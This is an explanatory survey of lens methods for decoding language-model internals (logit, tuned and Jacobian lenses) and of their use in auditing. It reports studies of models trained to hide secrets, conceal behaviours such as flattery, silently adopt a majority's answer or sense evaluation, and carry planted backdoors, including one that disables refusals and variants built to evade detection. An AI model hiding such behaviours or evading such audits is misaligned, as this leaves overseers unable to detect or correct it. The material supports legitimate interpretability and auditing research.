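Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction that does not train on the final answer. Working at Anthropic, they measured how small changes at one layer affect the model's later states. The Jacobian is the table of these effects: each entry gives the rate at which one number in a later vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes. The Jacobian lens (or J-lens) averages this table over many texts and positions:

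`J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t`

`Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(LN(J_l · h_l) · W_U)`

If J_l is the identity matrix, the second formula becomes the logit lens. Setting J_l to the identity is therefore an easy way to test an implementation, since the output should match the logit lens exactly.

Suppose, to illustrate the correction, that the residual stream has two entries. The unembedding matrix reads a token's logit from the first entry, but layer l stores the corresponding concept in the second, so h_l is (0, 1). The later layers add the second entry to the first. Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives the token a score of 0. The Jacobian J_l has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so J_l · h_l is (1, 1) and the corrected score is 1. In a real model, a direction's effect on the output varies with the text. Averaging the Jacobian over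 many contexts preserves the effects the direction tends to have across them and dilutes those specific to a single context.

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the J-lens from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For most of their results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The calculation needs one backward pass for each entry of the residual stream on each text, or 1,600 per text for the largest GPT-2, though a computer can run many passes together. The J-lens outperformed the other two lenses with as few as 10 texts, and more data improved it only modestly.

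### How the three lenses compare

For their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate word, which is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They recorded whether the word appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens scored lower than both. It recovered almost none of the intermediate words on word associations and poetry, probably because the next token there was only a full stop or a line break.

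One multi-step prompt shows how the lenses differ from layer to layer, with layers numbered by depth on a scale from 0 to 100. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The researchers chose their side-by-side examples to illustrate these failures, so the six-set comparison is better evidence of how common the failures are.

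The J-lens also did better in interventions. On the multi-step questions, removing the intermediate word's J-lens direction from the residual stream changed the model's output distribution roughly twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one intermediate word for another along J-lens directions changed the answer more often, in models of three sizes.

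The order reverses when the lenses are ranked by agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network. All three converge in the last few layers, and none gives meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. In those early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its constant vector, which is the same for every text. A sensible-looking tuned lens reading at an early layer may therefore depend little on the prompt.

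Most of the J-lens's measured gain seems to come from counting future tokens. Versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly at recovering intermediate words. This makes sense if a model retrieves facts before it needs them. At "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the", it may already represent "trumpet", though the next token is "plays". The logit lens can easily miss this because it decodes the next token, whereas the J-lens includes words the model may produce later. However, the score may understate the benefit of correcting each layer's representation, because it counts a word found at any layer, so finding the word earlier doesn't raise it.

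The logit lens outperformed the J-lens in an informal test on GPT-2. It ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, a task closer to its purpose. But the test used only 60 prompts, none with a known hidden intermediate result, and the J-lens was computed from only 30 to 150 texts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason to keep using the logit lens on that family, but it provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning in larger models.

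The same test showed a weakness in using rank as a measure. The final step adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and in GPT-2 small this amount correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the right token's typical rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A J-lens stripped of all but its largest entries won by rank at 7 of 11 layers, even though its top tokens were the same nine filler tokens, such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by producing them whatever the prompt. Researchers who compare lenses by rank should read the top tokens and include a baseline that always guesses the most frequent tokens.

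### Choosing a lens

The logit lens remains the sensible first choice because it needs no fitting. Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice, especially in later layers. If its readings are gibberish, or if they repeat the input or favour the same tokens on every prompt, the model probably needs a corrected lens.

The tuned lens is the better correction for finding the layer at which a prediction settles, or for comparing intermediate predictions with the final one. The J-lens is better for finding a step that the model computes but doesn't output, and agreement with the logit lens in later layers makes a reading more credible. Direct logit attribution needs neither correction, because it uses the actual final logits.

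Availability may also affect the choice of lens. Gurnee and colleagues released code for fitting a J-lens, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of open models, added the method in July. In October the site introduced a "J++ Lens", which it described as better, so researchers should state which variant they used.

All three lenses read out single tokens, so they can't show the full name of a concept that spans several. On a question that involves photosynthesis as an intermediate step, the J-lens shows at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words. It averages the model's internal state over passages that lead up to each word, then finds the direction that best separates those passages from the rest. It recovers "photosynthesis" in full, but it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word and, like the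 tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step.

Before relying on any lens for a new model, a researcher can test it on questions that the model answers correctly and that have a known intermediate step. The prompts from the six-set comparison are public. If the intermediate word ranks near the top of the lens's output on these questions but not on unrelated ones, the lens is detecting something specific to the prompt.

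## Using the logit lens to look for knowledge a model does not state

A language model's answers may leave out or contradict information encoded in its internal states. Training may have led it to omit a fact, agree with the user, or behave differently during a test. Questioning such a model is unreliable, but a method that reads its internal states doesn't rely on its answers, so it might reveal what is missing from them.

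In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Its report, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video looks normal, although the AI may represent the theft internally. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond instead of what a person watching the video would conclude.

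Nostalgebraist's 2020 post on the logit lens was about how GPT-2 forms predictions, but later posts on AI transparency, lying and alignment auditing linked to it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim, that the lens can reveal knowledge that a model "represents internally but suppresses in its final output".

Even if this is right, decoding a word does not show that a model believes something. A belief concerns a proposition, which can be true or false, but the lens scores only single tokens. If "gold" ranks high in a middle layer, the model may be about to output it, may be suppressing it, or may associate it with something in the prompt. *interpreting GPT* puts "believes" in quotation marks when it describes the lens as showing what GPT believes after each step.

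### Models trained to hide a secret

To test a method for finding hidden knowledge, researchers need model organisms, which are models whose secrets they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", but never says it. The word does not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

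To apply the logit lens, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the response. They discarded tokens the model had written and took the most probable of the rest as guesses. They used ten prompts per model and counted a success if the secret word appeared at least once. Asking for the word never worked. The lens's top guess succeeded for 35 percent of the models, and its top five guesses for 75 percent.

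Five guesses on each of ten prompts give up to 50 candidates per model, so the second figure partly reflects a longer list. Cywiński and colleagues also chose layer 32 because secret words often surfaced there, and choosing a layer this way requires models with known secrets. A second language model guessed the secret word from the hints alone for 95 percent of the models. The researchers doubt that this would work on a model hiding an objective, since such a model wouldn't be giving hints.

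Their October study added two more kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction that appears in its prompt only in an encoded form, and another behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, sees one exchange with the secret-keeping model, with or without a list of top logit lens tokens, and guesses the secret. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the encoded instruction, where it gives similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Guessing the gender at random would succeed half the time.

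| What the auditor receives | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt and reply | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, plus logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| The same, plus logit lens tokens from the original model | 19.4 | 13.3 | 51.5 |
| Direct question and reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Direct question, plus a message the model writes as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

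On ordinary prompts, the lens doubled the auditor's success with the secret word. Tokens from the model before it was trained on the secret made the auditor less successful, so the gain came from something the training had added. With the encoded instruction, however, the lens lowered the score. Comparing the residual stream directly with the tokens' embeddings raised it to 48.8, perhaps because this comparison can detect what the model represents at the current position as well as what comes next.

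The questioning method in the last row needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model continue the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". For two of the three secrets, this worked almost every time and far better than the lens.

Nearly every method failed on direct questions about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a question without using the word internally, so on most of these runs the lens can't detect it. The model still knows the word, and this knowledge shows up when someone asks for a hint. A word's absence from the lens output on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know it.

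### Auditing without knowing what to look for

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a more open task than the secret-word tests, in which the auditors knew what kind of secret to expect. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Further training made the models much less likely to disclose the behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

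With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. This tool has another language model write many varied text openings, which the target model continues as plain text outside the chat format.

The logit lens tool decoded tokens from layer 50 on 50 generic prompts and showed the agent only those at positions where that layer's prediction differed enough from the model's final prediction. It helped the agent little on any type of target model.

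Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of the difficulty, across the tools they tested, came from how the agent used the evidence. It sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate signal from noise in the tool's output, or didn't turn a useful clue into a hypothesis. A lens is also less suited to this task than to the secret-word game, because no single token stands for a habit such as flattery, and a generic prompt may not activate a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations.

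### Agents that adopt a majority's answer

A model's answers can also differ from what it represents even when it hasn't been trained to keep secrets. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied agents that drop a correct answer when others disagree. An agent first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", where the answer depends on a country that nobody names. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completes the statement again.

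Ni and Zou read the residual stream at the point where the second answer begins. They measured how often the unnamed link, here "Spain", was among a lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for a control link that appears nowhere in the conversation. They used separate facts to choose the layers before running the test.

Between 8 and 90 percent of the agents switched to the peers' answer, depending on the model. Among these agents, the Jacobian lens scored 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 for any model. The rule for choosing layers favoured the Jacobian lens for two of the models, but for Gemma it did not take the logit lens into account, so Gemma gives the fairest comparison.

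These scores depend heavily on the cutoff. If only the top 10 tokens count, the Jacobian lens's score falls to 0.12 on Qwen3.5-4B and to zero on the other three models, so an analyst who reads only those tokens would miss nearly all of the signal. With no cutoff, the logit lens also ranks the original link above the control, and on Gemma it does so slightly better than the Jacobian lens.

Ni and Zou say that a positive reading doesn't show that the agent believes the original premise. They tested whether the model could still use that premise by adding the link's Jacobian lens direction to the residual stream of agents that had switched. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a control link. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 percent. It had no effect in Gemma, although the link was about as readable there as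 in the larger Qwen model. Being able to read a word therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on it. The failed intervention in Gemma doesn't show that the answer is independent of the word either, since the model may use the information in a way that adding a single direction doesn't reproduce.

Low readings were just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator told agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they thought, the original link nearly vanished from the Jacobian lens in three of the four models, but such an agent has no need to work out its own answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, Ni and Zou tried to read the letter of a multiple-choice answer directly. As a check, they told the agent to report a letter other than its own choice, and the readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. They then switched from reading answers to reading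 the unnamed link.

Reading the agents' internal states with the logit lens didn't give more accurate answers overall. In all four models, when three copies debated freely, a majority vote on their stated answers after the first round of discussion was at least as accurate as a vote based on the lens.

### How training affects what a lens can read

Except for *Silent Dissent*, these tests use models that researchers trained to hide something. If that training leaves unusually obvious traces, a lens will look better than it would on a model that developed a secret during ordinary training. This happened in an early draft of the October secret-word study. The researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model only on data related to the secret, and methods that read internal states were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. For the final version, they added ten times as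 much unrelated chat data.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to decode the average difference between the trained model's activations and the original's. For each lens, they added up the probability on quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens.

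The way a model acquired a quirk strongly affected how easy the quirk was to read. The gap between the easiest and hardest versions of a quirk was usually large, and which training methods made a quirk easier to read varied by quirk. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap. Quirks were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses. Many logit lens scores were no better than the noise level, which the researchers estimated by looking for words related to the other quirks.

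The October study's remedy, mixing in unrelated data, lowered readability in some cases but not others, so a mixed dataset alone does not guarantee a realistic test. The lens scores also depend on someone knowing the quirk and picking out the relevant words, which makes the task easier than a real audit. Success with a lens on one model organism is therefore weak evidence about another model, even one with the same behaviour.

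Knowledge that a model does not state is also difficult to detect when it varies from prompt to prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark its answer with a special symbol when it recognizes a test. They found that neither the Jacobian lens nor two other kinds of method could reliably predict the mark from the model's activations.

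### Naming a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested whether they could use lenses to identify the behaviour without the trigger. They found the main directions in which the backdoored model's weights or activations differed from the original's, and decoded each direction into a ranked list of tokens. They tested 12 settings in total, including variants designed to escape detection.

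The J++ lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens, was the best decoder for differences in weights. It ranked a word for the behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed it among the first ten tokens in 11 of them. The plain Jacobian lens usually ranked the word higher than the logit lens did within individual layers, but it also promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so its combined list was rarely better.

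One backdoor makes the model bring up whales. In the combined list, the first whale-related word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++ lens. The logit lens's list began with fragments such as "for", "s" and "v". An auditor who wasn't expecting whales would have had little reason to pick out the 28th entry, and might easily have come up with a wrong explanation based on some other word. The rankings rely on target words chosen in advance, which a real auditor doesn't have.

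Another backdoor switches off the model's refusals of harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one of the two versions of this backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The high ranks reflected a change in how the model refuses after training, so they were not evidence of a hidden trigger.

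A simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text did as well as any lens on the backdoors without evasive training. On most of the evasive variants, that comparison no longer found the target word, while the weight-based methods still ranked it high. On other variants, the weight-based methods failed and the output comparison worked as well as before.

### Objections, hypotheses and controls

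Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 post "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" is the highest-rated of the posts that link to *interpreting GPT*. It disputes most of the ways interpretability is supposed to make AI safer, including by detecting deception. In both the secret-word experiments and AuditBench, the best methods that used only the model's text beat the logit lens, which gives this criticism some support. The evasive backdoors are a counterexample, because a method that decodes weights found what a comparison of outputs missed.

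In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a browser tool for people without a research background. They warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank near the top. Before building the tool, they held a workshop in which philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on their own questions. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" near the top in several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably for "copilot". The word is suggestive, but the student was unsure how to draw any general conclusion from it. Several participants asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

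The usual reply is that lens readings are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other tests must then confirm. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both secret-word studies, takes this view. This use suits the method because a reading takes very little compute and a wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens and saw that when a model converts a word from one non-Latin script to another, pieces of the word in Latin letters often appear in the later layers. They suspected that Latin script has a special role inside the model, and looked for the components that control which script it writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, they copied the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. Doing this throughout the response switched the output to the native script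 every time, while copying the outputs of five random heads had no such effect. The experiment shows that these heads control the choice of script, but not whether the model needs the Latin-letter pieces that the lens displayed.

Each way of over-reading a lens calls for its own control:

| Possible mistake | Control |
|---|---|
| The word is readable, but the model doesn't use it | Remove, add or swap its representation, and compare the effect with that of a control word |
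| The word would appear anyway | Apply the same lens to the original model, to unrelated prompts and to a control word |
| The word is missing, so the model seems not to know it | Check that the lens finds the word on prompts where the model must use it |
| The concept has no single token | Choose a group of related words in advance, or test the behaviour directly |
| The analyst picks a suggestive word from a long list | Fix the layers, cutoff and scoring rule on separate examples, and have someone who doesn't know the answer read the list |
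| The lens detects the topic of the training data instead of a hidden behaviour | Train a control model on the same prompts with normal answers |
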